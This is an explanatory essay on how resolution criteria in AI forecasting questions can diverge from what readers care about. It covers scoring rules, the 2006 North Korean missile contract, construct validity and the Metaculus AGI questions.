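# Resolution Criteria in AI Forecasting Questions: What They Measure and What Strategists Need to Know

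## Forecasting questions and the gap between their wording and their purpose

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for settling its answer. Resolving the question means applying those rules once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives "Will Brent Crude Oil top $140/barrel before May 2022?" as a model question. Anyone can settle it by looking up the oil price.

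Questions about AI take the same form, but what people want to know about AI is seldom as easy to measure as the price of oil. For example, a minister may wonder when machines will take over the work of AI researchers, but no published data series tracks this. The question writer has to pick an observable event to stand in for the idea. In measurement terms, the idea is the construct and the event is a proxy. Many readers use the resulting forecast as if it were about the construct, when it is about the proxy.

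### Who makes the forecasts

Anyone with a Metaculus account can enter a probability and revise it until the question closes. Forecasters earn scores, some tournaments pay prizes, and the site's administrators decide how each question resolves.

A prediction market produces its forecast through trading. According to Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026), the basic contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price corresponds to a probability. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain by buying at 45 cents, and such purchases push the price up. Kalshi and Polymarket run these markets for real money. Manifold uses play money and lets any user open a market. The market's creator usually decides how it resolves, though the company can overrule that decision, as CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review* notes.

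The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Each month it puts questions to more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 60 "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. It publishes each group's median answer and spread, with a summary of the written reasons. Metaculus forecasts come from whoever chooses to take part, but LEAP selects its participants, so readers at least know whose opinions the median summarises.

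The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts AI milestones with a model rather than by combining a crowd's predictions. The group defines the milestones itself, writes down assumptions about trends in AI, and uses them to compute a range of dates. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Readers can inspect the assumptions that lead to the dates.

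### From many forecasts to one number

The headline figure on Metaculus is a median of users' standing forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the aggregate is 70%. Cedar then forecasts 20%, which lowers the aggregate to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, twenty points below where it started, although nobody has changed their mind. The median is not very sensitive to extreme forecasts, however. If Cedar had forecast 1%, the three-person aggregate would still have been 60%.

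For a date question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. In early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 29 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. This is also a median, so the crowd gives roughly even odds that the event will come before that day. The exact day results from calculating the median and doesn't reflect a view about late April in particular.

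Scoring is harder than it looks, because a careless rule rewards people for misreporting what they believe. Suppose forecasters earn the probability that they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries this on the roll of a fair die, where the chance of a six is about 17%. An honest forecaster averages 0.72. One who announces 5% averages 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, by contrast, stating your real belief gives the best average score. Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithmic rule

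score = ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On the same die the honest forecast now averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54.

For yes-or-no questions, the site rescales this to 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and forecasts 80% will score +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, an average of about +28 if their belief is accurate. If they forecast 90% instead, the scores become +85 and −232, and the average falls to about +21. Confident errors are penalized heavily, with a wrong forecast at the site's maximum of 99.9% losing 897 points.

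### Why strict criteria pull a question away from its purpose

The scoring formula's only input is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, so everyone must be forecasting the same outcome. Suppose half the forecasters on a question take "war" to mean a formal declaration and the other half take it to mean fighting. Whichever way the administrators rule, some careful forecasters will lose points because they interpreted the word differently. The median will also combine answers to two different questions, so it won't be a forecast of either. Metaculus therefore compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators resolve questions by the written text whenever they can.

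The work of resolving questions also favors ones that are easy to settle. We learn almost nothing from a single outcome about whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%, so a track record takes many questions, and someone has to resolve each one. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work.

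Both pressures favour named sources and published figures, which people compile for their own purposes. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question and suggests asking instead for the country's 2050 score in *Freedom in the World*, an annual report. The replacement is a good question because nobody could dispute the score, but it is about something other than collapse. An economy could fall apart while the score stayed high, and the score could fall in a country nowhere near collapse.

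The guidelines also include the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. One of the examples that do not clearly pass is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The guidelines recommend splitting a vague question into several testable ones. A question about American decline, for example, could be split into questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place as a reserve currency and the ratio of public debt to GDP. This helps, but the reader must still decide how much each part counts.

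Manifold lets the creator of a question such as "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" resolve it by personal judgement. Its founders' launch post, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, compares platforms that insist on objective criteria to the drunk who searches under the streetlight because the light is better there. Personal judgement allows a question's wording to stay close to its purpose, but traders then have to forecast how the creator will judge the outcome as well as the outcome itself.

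*Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, February 2006) treated the gap between a question's wording and its purpose as a basic problem of the field, because people are often interested in outcomes that can't be written into a contract. A costly example followed in July 2006.

### The North Korean missile contract

Tradesports, an exchange run from Dublin, listed a contract that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July 2006. A further rule named the US Department of Defense as the source that would confirm both the launch and the exit.

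On 4 July 2006 North Korea fired seven missiles. At that evening's White House *Press Briefing on North Korea Missile Launch* (2006), when only five had been confirmed, the press secretary told reporters that all five had fallen in the Sea of Japan. The national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said the Scuds "went out about 275 miles". The blogger skirchner pointed out in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (2006) that North Korean airspace ends 12 nautical miles from the coast.

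The Pentagon also acknowledged the launches and placed the landings in the Sea of Japan. But it did not explicitly state that any missile had left North Korean airspace, as a trader complained in a letter that National Review printed. The exchange asked for such a statement and, according to its spokesman, Matt Bonner, was told that none would come because the specifics were a matter of national intelligence and security. On 17 July the exchange announced that it had received no confirmation and would not rely on unverifiable information from third parties. The contract expired at zero, so those who had bet on a launch lost their money even though the Pentagon had acknowledged the launches.

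The letter in National Review gives the last trade, some time after the launches, as 33.5. A reader who took that price for the probability of a launch would have put it at one in three, for something that had already happened on the record. The chance of a payout was really a product:

P(payout) = P(a missile leaves the airspace) × P(the Pentagon confirms it, given that it did).

Before July, a trader who overlooked the second factor was treating it as 1. After 4 July, the first factor was effectively 1, so the price combined an estimate of the second with guesses about what the exchange would do. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted at the time, in *A Predictions Markets Mess* (2006), that the market had become a forecast of whether the Pentagon would acknowledge a launch.

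The exchange would have struggled to honour the spirit of the contract, because traders could not agree on what it was. In *north korean contract*, james (2006) thought the spirit was whether North Korea would fire in a way that showed clear aggression towards its neighbours, and that the contract should settle at zero. Another trader replied that the point was whether North Korea would test any missiles. A third noted that if the exchange had paid out, everyone who had bet against a launch would have had a grievance, because the written condition had not been met.

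Peter (2006), who had not traded the contract, blamed its drafting in *Tradesports Claim Definition*. In Peter's view, the exchange had left people confused about whether the contract was about the Pentagon's confirmation or about the missiles themselves, with Pentagon statements used only to clear up doubt. The exchange's chief executive, John Delaney, later admitted to "an issue with our North Korean market definition", in a passage quoted by Midas Oracle, a blog highly critical of the exchange. Metaculus now makes much the same distinction between questions about what a particular body reports and questions about the truth that use the body's report as an approximation. It concedes that in many cases the question author's intention is unclear.

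### Gaps at the start and gaps that open later

The clause that made the missile contract fail was in the rules from the first day, and anyone reading them could have found the gap by asking how a launch might take place without the Pentagon saying where the missile went. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a similar gap in a contract from the same exchange, on whether Yasser Arafat would depart the Palestinian state by the end of 2005. When Arafat fell ill in late 2004, traders argued over whether medical treatment in Paris counted as departing, and whether death did. The exchange ruled that his death counted but his treatment in Paris did not. The two economists concluded that sometimes no definition captures the event of interest perfectly.

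With drift, by contrast, the proxy is sound when the question writer chooses it, and the gap opens later because the world, the technology or the measure changes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz imagine a market on crime in Baghdad. The contract would have to use reported crime, which may have tracked actual crime well enough in the past. Beyond some level of disorder, however, reports may fall as crime rises, perhaps because victims give up on the police. Readers would then take a correct forecast of fewer reports to mean that crime will fall, when it will rise.

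A change in technology can also break the link between a question's wording and its purpose. Computational Complexity proposes a market on whether anyone will factor the RSA numbers, large numbers set as a public challenge, by a given date. The result would be easy to verify by multiplying the factors together. Some traders would buy because they expect quantum computers to do the factoring soon, so they would be treating it as a proxy for progress in quantum computing. That proxy fails if somebody finds a fast enough method for ordinary computers, because the question could then resolve yes without a quantum computer, however strictly it was worded.

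Metaculus notes that many questions assume, without stating it, that a data source will keep its methodology. People with money at stake can also tamper with the measurement. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity pointed to a news report that someone had allegedly warmed a weather sensor with a hairdryer to win a bet on the temperature.

Careful reading before a question opens can catch a gap of the first kind. Catching drift requires continued attention, and the strictness that makes scoring fair also makes the wording harder to fix. Metaculus strongly discourages edits to an open question because new wording could change the meaning of forecasts people have already made. Long-range AI questions are very vulnerable to drift because some run for a decade or more, and a test that looked demanding when the author chose it can be routine two years later.

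### What strategists need to know

AI forecasts matter most to people who must make decisions before the outcome is known. Governments have to decide when rules and inspectors should be in place. AI companies decide how much security and oversight to build before more capable systems arrive. Funders weigh grants that would produce results in two years against grants that need ten, and safety researchers choose problems they hope to solve in time. Many of these decisions depend on three constructs.

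One is AI systems doing AI research without people. If each generation of systems can speed up the development of the next, a government may have far less time to react than the past pace of progress suggests.

Another is AI running projects unsupervised for weeks or months, setting its own intermediate steps and recovering from its own mistakes. Employers care about this, and it also matters for safety, because the longer a system works between checks, the more can go wrong before anyone notices.

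Another development is AI doing physical work at scale, in factories, on building sites and in homes. Scale matters because one robot that can assemble a cabinet demonstrates only a capability. Ten million of them would also be evidence about manufacturing, cost, demand and how much the economy still depends on human manual labor.

None of the three has an agreed measure, so every public forecast about them is a forecast of some proxy. Forecasts published in 2026 under similar labels range from 2027 to 2050. It is unclear how much of that spread comes from disagreement about the future and how much from differences between the questions.

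## How to test a question for construct validity

A reader who wants to know how much of that spread comes from the questions has to judge how well each question's criteria represent the idea behind it. Psychologists faced the same problem seventy years ago, when they wanted to measure traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Their method works for forecasting questions with a few changes.

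### Origins in psychology

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests were easy to check. For example, an employer who uses a block test to predict job performance can see whether the high scorers turn out to be good workers. Tests of qualities like anxiety were harder, because no outside fact settles how anxious a person is. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for these cases. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that the issue arises whenever psychologists have no criterion that they accept as fully defining the quality they want to measure.

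They imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. To separate the two, suppose the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this pattern from a test of anxiety, and it counts against ambition. The near-zero correlations are as important to this conclusion as the higher ones.

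*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a test can go wrong. Under-representation means the test omits part of the construct. Irrelevant variance means scores depend on something outside the construct, which can make the test too hard or too easy. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low for what they know. A reading test based on a famous passage gives scores that are too high to anyone who already knows it. Messick thought every assessment has both problems to some degree.

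Messick also held that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test itself, so the same exam can be a good measure for one purpose and a poor one for another. For example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant if an examiner wants to measure mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the construct if the aim is to measure a broader mathematical competence.

### From psychological tests to AI benchmarks

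In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. One of their cases is software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care programs. The programs are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs instead, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Costs also depend on how easily a patient can get treatment. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients picked by one model were Black. More accurate predictions would not have solved this, because the models would still have been predicting costs rather than needs.

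Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models, have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Forecasting questions about AI often use a benchmark score as their proxy, so flaws in the benchmark also affect the question.

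Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the logic of such claims as

*M* and *A* → *I*,

where *M* is the measured score, *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and *A* is the set of assumptions that would make the conclusion follow. Their method is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions, gather evidence for and against each, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports.

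Freiesleben and Zezulka tried this on ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs name the object in a photograph. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, but such low error rates did not carry over to new photographs. When other researchers collected a fresh set by the original procedure, the programs did about 11 to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence of which programs are better but reject it as a measure of general error rates. Forecasting questions often ask when a model will reach a fixed score, which is a problem because the absolute scores held up badly on the new photographs.

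### What changes when the test is about the future

To test a forecasting question for construct validity, the reader has to think through how it could resolve "yes" without the construct being present, or the reverse, and judge how likely each is. A psychologist can give a test to five hundred people and calculate how the scores relate to other things. But a forecasting question resolves only once, often long after people needed the answer, so nobody can observe how often its "yes" goes along with the construct.

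A forecasting site's good track record doesn't show that its questions have construct validity. If events that the site puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, its users are good at predicting how questions will resolve, but the questions could still be poor stand-ins for what readers want to know.

Messick described validity as an evolving property. Users of an ordinary test can recheck its validity every few years, but the writer of a forecasting question has to allow for drift in validity in advance.

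### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the construct, and the decision that depends on it.
2. List what the construct includes.
3. Mark what the criteria leave out.
4. List the ways to get a "yes" without the construct, and the ways to get the construct without a "yes".
5. Look for other measures that should agree.
6. Ask what would change if people aimed at the test.

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, contains a useful question to practice on: "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" Suppose someone reopened it with a deadline of 2030.

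Whether the question is valid depends on who is using it and for what. A safety researcher might read the forecast to decide whether to build ties with companies or with government agencies, in which case the construct is something like "a government controls the most advanced AI development". An investor in an AI company might read the same forecast because they fear losing their shares. Their construct is expropriation, which the question's wording fits much better.

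Question writers don't always start from a decision. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the qualities its creators wanted in a set of questions for comparing AI forecasters. The primary ones include separating good forecasters from bad and resolving within a reasonable time, while relevance to decisions is secondary. That makes sense for their purpose, but anyone who later uses such a forecast for planning has to check for themselves whether the question is relevant to their decision.

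It also helps to say which stage of a technology the construct refers to. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

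The construct "control over AI development" could include deciding which systems a lab trains, who may use them, who sees the research and who runs the company. It is best to list these elements before studying the criteria closely, because a list written afterward tends to resemble the criteria.

The criteria for nationalization cover only ownership. A government could also control a lab through defense contracts, emergency orders, secrecy rules or seats on the board, but none of these would count toward resolution.

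Omissions like this can bias a forecast in either direction. Sarma and colleagues argue that prediction markets probably give dates that are too early for AGI, because resolvable criteria have to be narrower than most ideas of AGI and narrower targets are easier to hit. This is right when the construct requires many things at once and the criteria test only a few of them. For example, a system might pass a law exam years before it can do a lawyer's job. But government control can come about by any of several routes, and the criteria count only one, so a "yes" is rarer than government control itself and comes later.

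A question's answer can fail to match the construct it is meant to measure. The Parallel Forecast guide describes a case in which the US government nationalizes Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing. Because Ford has a self-driving research division, the government would arguably have nationalized an AI lab, and the question could resolve yes. I would call this a false yes, since the safety researcher would learn nothing from it about who controls advanced AI. A false no would occur if the government directed every leading lab by contract but owned none of them.

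The political scientist Allan Dafoe has stated what a good indicator needs in terms of these two cases. Let *E* be the important event, or a near occurrence of it, and let *Y* be a "yes" on the question. Dafoe's conditions are

P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1.

A question should be almost certain to resolve yes if the event happens or nearly happens, and almost certain to resolve no otherwise. False noes lower P(*Y* | *E*), and false yeses lower P(not *Y* | not *E*). The North Korean missile contract had a high enough P(not *Y* | not *E*), because the Pentagon would hardly have confirmed a launch that never took place, but the events of July 2006 showed that its P(*Y* | *E*) was too low.

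A question needs to meet both conditions, since either is easy to meet alone. "Will any company release a new AI model next year?" would resolve yes in every future where something momentous happens in AI, but also in nearly every future where nothing momentous does. A question with twenty demanding requirements would almost never give a false yes, but it would miss most of the events it was meant to detect. Adding a requirement can never raise P(*Y* | *E*) or lower P(not *Y* | not *E*), so fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, counting only the three labs that spend the most on training AI would exclude Ford, but the question would then resolve no if the government took over the fourth-largest spender.

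The words "near occurrence" allow early warnings, so a question that resolves yes shortly before the event still counts as accurate. It may be more useful to a government than one that resolves afterwards. But someone has to decide how close to the event counts as "near", and that depends on how long the government needs to prepare.

Both probabilities will usually be rough guesses, but it still matters whether the chance of a false no is closer to 5% or 50%. A reader with estimates of both probabilities can turn a forecast of *Y* into an approximate probability of *E*.

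**One test is whether other measures agree with the forecast.** If a government were taking control of AI development, we would expect other signs, such as more lab staff with security clearances, a larger share of lab revenue from government contracts, and officials taking part in release decisions. If the forecast rose sharply while none of these changed, the forecasters might be expecting something like the Ford case.

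Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is surprising. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which might explain some of the delay, but they also cite the gap as an example of how much the framing of a question affects the answers. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two measures disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the fault is in one measure, the other, or our idea of the construct. At the least, a planner shouldn't quote either date as the year when machines will be able to do all human work.

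Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests, but many crimes don't lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. Its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that count arrests, which would be falsely reassuring. Similarly, two forecasting sites that use the same resolution criteria should produce similar forecasts, however poor the criteria are.

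**What happens if people target the resolution criterion?** *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone went on his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more. With AI questions, the pressure is more likely to come from companies that want a high benchmark score for its own sake. A government that wanted control of a company without the political consequences of nationalization could also keep its stake just small enough to avoid that label.

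Such pressure doesn't always ruin a measure. Researchers competed on ImageNet for years and could have tailored their programs to its particular photographs. Yet the newer, more accurate programs lost less accuracy on the fresh photographs than the older ones did. The researchers who ran that comparison attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of photographs were assembled, not to tailoring.

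### Ambiguous questions and misaligned questions

Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions, where it is unclear how the rules apply, from misaligned ones, where the rules don't match what the person asking cares about. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". One candidate was a company's test kitchen that gave its cultured meat away at first. They had to bring in an arbiter. The missile contract had clear rules but was misaligned.

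More precise wording reduces ambiguity but can worsen misalignment. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the more detail a writer adds to the criteria, the more likely the criteria are to differ seriously from the headline. Each added clause can make the question resolve in a way that doesn't match the construct.

### Six common failures

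The Parallel Forecast guide lists six ways technical forecasting questions fail. Two of them, ambiguity and underspecification, fall under Gil's heading of ambiguous questions. Ambiguity comes from terms with several meanings, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge". Underspecification means that the rules don't cover some possible outcome. In the guide's example, a question resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition is better than human speech recognition. The rules don't cover an article that finds the software better in a few settings and worse in most. Writers should fix these problems before estimating Dafoe's probabilities, because P(*Y* | *E*) has no definite value while *Y* is undefined.

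A spurious resolution satisfies the wording of a question but not the intention behind it, as in the Ford example. The guide gives another example, adapted from a real question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life. A warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved the question as "yes", though the question was presumably about conflict between states.

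Trivial pathways are more serious, because the unrelated cause accounts for most of the forecast. One of the guide's examples asks when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hardcoded knowledge. The answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try, even though the game appears to test physical reasoning by requiring players to predict how structures will collapse. The yearly competition attracted little interest, and performance had even declined. Once a forecaster knew whether anyone would try, learning more about the difficulty of physical reasoning would barely change the forecast. A forecaster could therefore predict a late date even if AI was already capable of winning.

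The guide makes the same point with a question on how little practice the best program for Dota 2, a complex team game, would need in 2020. A forecaster would do best to work out whether OpenAI, which had built the leading program, planned to build another, even though the question seems to be about progress in machine learning. Both examples show irrelevant variance in Messick's sense, and step 4 should catch them as false noes.

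Badly set parameters are thresholds that make a question uninformative. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs might be very different from the date when it can do 99.999%, because a few odd occupations (the guide suggests underwater basket weaving) could take much longer to automate for uninteresting reasons. There was also no point in asking whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020. The guide favors values that make the answer as uncertain as possible. This makes good use of forecasters' effort, but the decision from step 1 should take priority. If a ministry has to act once investment passes a certain level, it needs the probability for that level, even if the probability is only 10%.

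Bad incentives can distort a forecast even when the criteria match the construct perfectly. On the question "Will the world end in 2024?", a forecaster does best by entering the lowest probability the site allows, because nobody could collect a reward for a higher one if the world ended. Both of Dafoe's conditions hold, but the forecast doesn't reflect what people believe. The six steps won't reveal this problem, so a reader also needs to check how the site rewards its forecasters.

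### Whether skilled forecasters solve the problem

Many experienced forecasters read the criteria closely and allow for any gap between them and the headline. This protects their scores, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the headline.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI system will be able to pass some test by 2030, but only a 50% chance that anyone will run the test if one can. The right forecast for a system passing the test by 2030 is then 40%. A reader who sees 40% next to a headline about AI capability will conclude that the capability probably won't arrive, when the forecaster thinks it probably will. A forecaster who forgot that someone has to run the test would have entered 80%, which would have better reflected their view of the capability but earned a worse score on average.

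Gil describes this as a choice of who loses. If forecasters anticipate the gap, the person asking gets an answer to a different question. If they overlook it, the person asking gets useful information, but the forecasters lose points or money. Gil thinks the missile contract was mostly the second case, because traders seem to have assumed the Pentagon would confirm any launch.

Real-money traders have since overlooked such gaps. The LessWrong commenter describes a market on the regulated exchange Kalshi headlined "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" The rules counted only forgiveness by law or executive order. When debt relief came by another route, many traders lost money because they had missed this restriction.

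Even when a question's wording is clear, some forecasters may predict the headline while others predict the resolution criteria, and the median can mix the two. When forecasters explain their reasoning, as the LEAP panel does, readers can check whether they discussed the capability or the chance that somebody would test it.

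## Questions that ask for the date of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, though researchers disagree about what qualifies. The two best-known public questions about when it will arrive were both posted on Metaculus in 2020. Each uses four tests in place of a definition and resolves when a single system can pass them all.

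### The question about weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020. Its author, who uses the name Anthony, wanted to narrow the range of expert opinion. The middle half of one survey's forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The original text, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), gives the goal of AI research as a machine that can perform "the same general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving tasks humans can". That is as close as it comes to naming a construct. It then sets four criteria, all of them supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

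1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
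4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this, a requirement meant to rule out four specialized programs presented as one. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects on the screen while it plays.

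In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. This is good evidence that AI has the first three abilities, but it doesn't show that the criteria as written have been met, because Mollick's examples are three different systems.

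Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with ability. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so someone would have to volunteer to organize a test of that type. The SAT clause is presumably meant to stop a system from passing by memorizing old exams. Current models do SAT mathematics with ease, but their developers train them on enormous collections of text, and a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that anyone would remove the SAT questions "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". The clause therefore introduces irrelevant variance, because a strong model could fail it while a weaker one with cleaner training data passed.

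Traders on that market disagreed about which requirements were still unmet. One thought that only the Turing test and the "unified" clause remained. Another answered that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard. A third was betting on "no" because of the game and the "unified" clause.

Of the four criteria, the game most plausibly tests an ability that AI systems still lack. It is the only one that requires a system to learn an unfamiliar activity by doing it, and it rewards the player so rarely that a beginner makes almost no progress by trial and error. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper on hard Atari games, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified the need to fetch a key in Montezuma's Revenge but consistently failed to do so. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested newer general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20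 other Atari games, pausing the game while each model chose its next action. Even with these pauses, specialized game-playing programs came first on 14 of the 16 games for which such programs were available.

Neither study gave a model the practice that the criterion allows, so neither shows whether a current system could meet it. Fu and colleagues chose games that a person could understand from a 30-second clip. They also avoided games with sparse feedback, which would tend to exclude Montezuma's Revenge. By the time their paper appeared in November 2026, the companies had released stronger models than the ones it covers.

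### A list resolves on its last item

The question resolves when a system meets the last of the criteria, whichever that turns out to be. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which a system first meets each one, then the date of the whole list is

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄),

leaving aside the extra requirement that it be the same system each time. The probability of a "yes" by some date is the probability that all four have happened by then.

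Suppose a question has four criteria, each 80% likely to be met by the end of a given year. The probability that all four are met is 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent and 80% if they are always met together. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of every criterion and still give answers on opposite sides of 50%. If the criteria are independent, the probability of meeting all four reaches 50% only when each is about 84% likely, so the median date for the full list is later than the median for any single criterion.

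AI abilities tend to improve together because the same models and the same spending drive them, which pulls the answer toward 80%. But people may decide independently whether to stage each test, since someone who organizes a Turing test has no particular reason to set up an Atari game. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all four abilities arrive together by some date, but two of the tests need an organizer, and each has an independent 70% chance of getting one. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%, which is less than half the probability that AI has the abilities.

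If Mollick's count is right, three of the four criteria have been met, and the forecast for general intelligence now depends largely on the fourth, which concerns one video game. News that AI had become much better at chemistry or law would give a forecaster little reason to change the date, but a hobbyist with the right training setup might bring it forward by a year.

The history of the estimate fits this. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median at the end of October 2022 as 2028. The median was 19 April 2027 in August 2025 and 23 June 2028 around June 2026, so it moved fourteen months later during ten months in which models improved a great deal. It then moved earlier again, to 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability after 1 November 2029. The question was still open in late 2026.

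### The stronger question

The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a more demanding question later in 2020, on when "the first general AI system" would be devised, tested and publicly announced. Metaculus again requires one unified system, but the bar is now what at least some humans can do. The system must:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine;
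2. assemble a detailed model car from instructions, when equipped with a suitable robot body;
3. answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset created by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one attempt at each.

These criteria cover more of what people mean by general intelligence than the earlier set, including physical work, wide knowledge and a conversation long enough for a clever judge to find weaknesses. However, a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car, and nothing on the list requires original research, a weeks-long project or learning a job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether it would be absurd to call the system that resolves the Metaculus question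 AGI. The market's creator will consider whether anything fundamental stops that system from running a company or developing new medicines. The market's probability was 76%, although hardly anyone had traded.

The third criterion includes a minimum score of 75% in each of the dataset's 57 subjects. If a system had an independent 99% chance of reaching that score in each subject, its chance of doing so in all 57 would be only 56%. In practice the subjects are far from independent, but a faulty answer key in one could still delay the question's resolution. The wording that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* archived on 26 February 2026 requires only the 90% average.

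The stronger question's date has moved much more than the weaker one's. Hadshar records that its median was 2040 at the end of October 2022. Three years later it was June 2033. In 2026 it moved from April 2033 in late February to September 2032 in mid-March, 8 November 2030 in the second half of the year, and 29 April 2030 in early December. The median thus became ten years earlier in about four years. The uncertainty is still wide. When the median was November 2030, the forecasters put a quarter of their probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

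### How much wording can move an answer

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Different random subsets of respondents received different versions of a question, so differences between the answers should mostly reflect the questions, not who received them.

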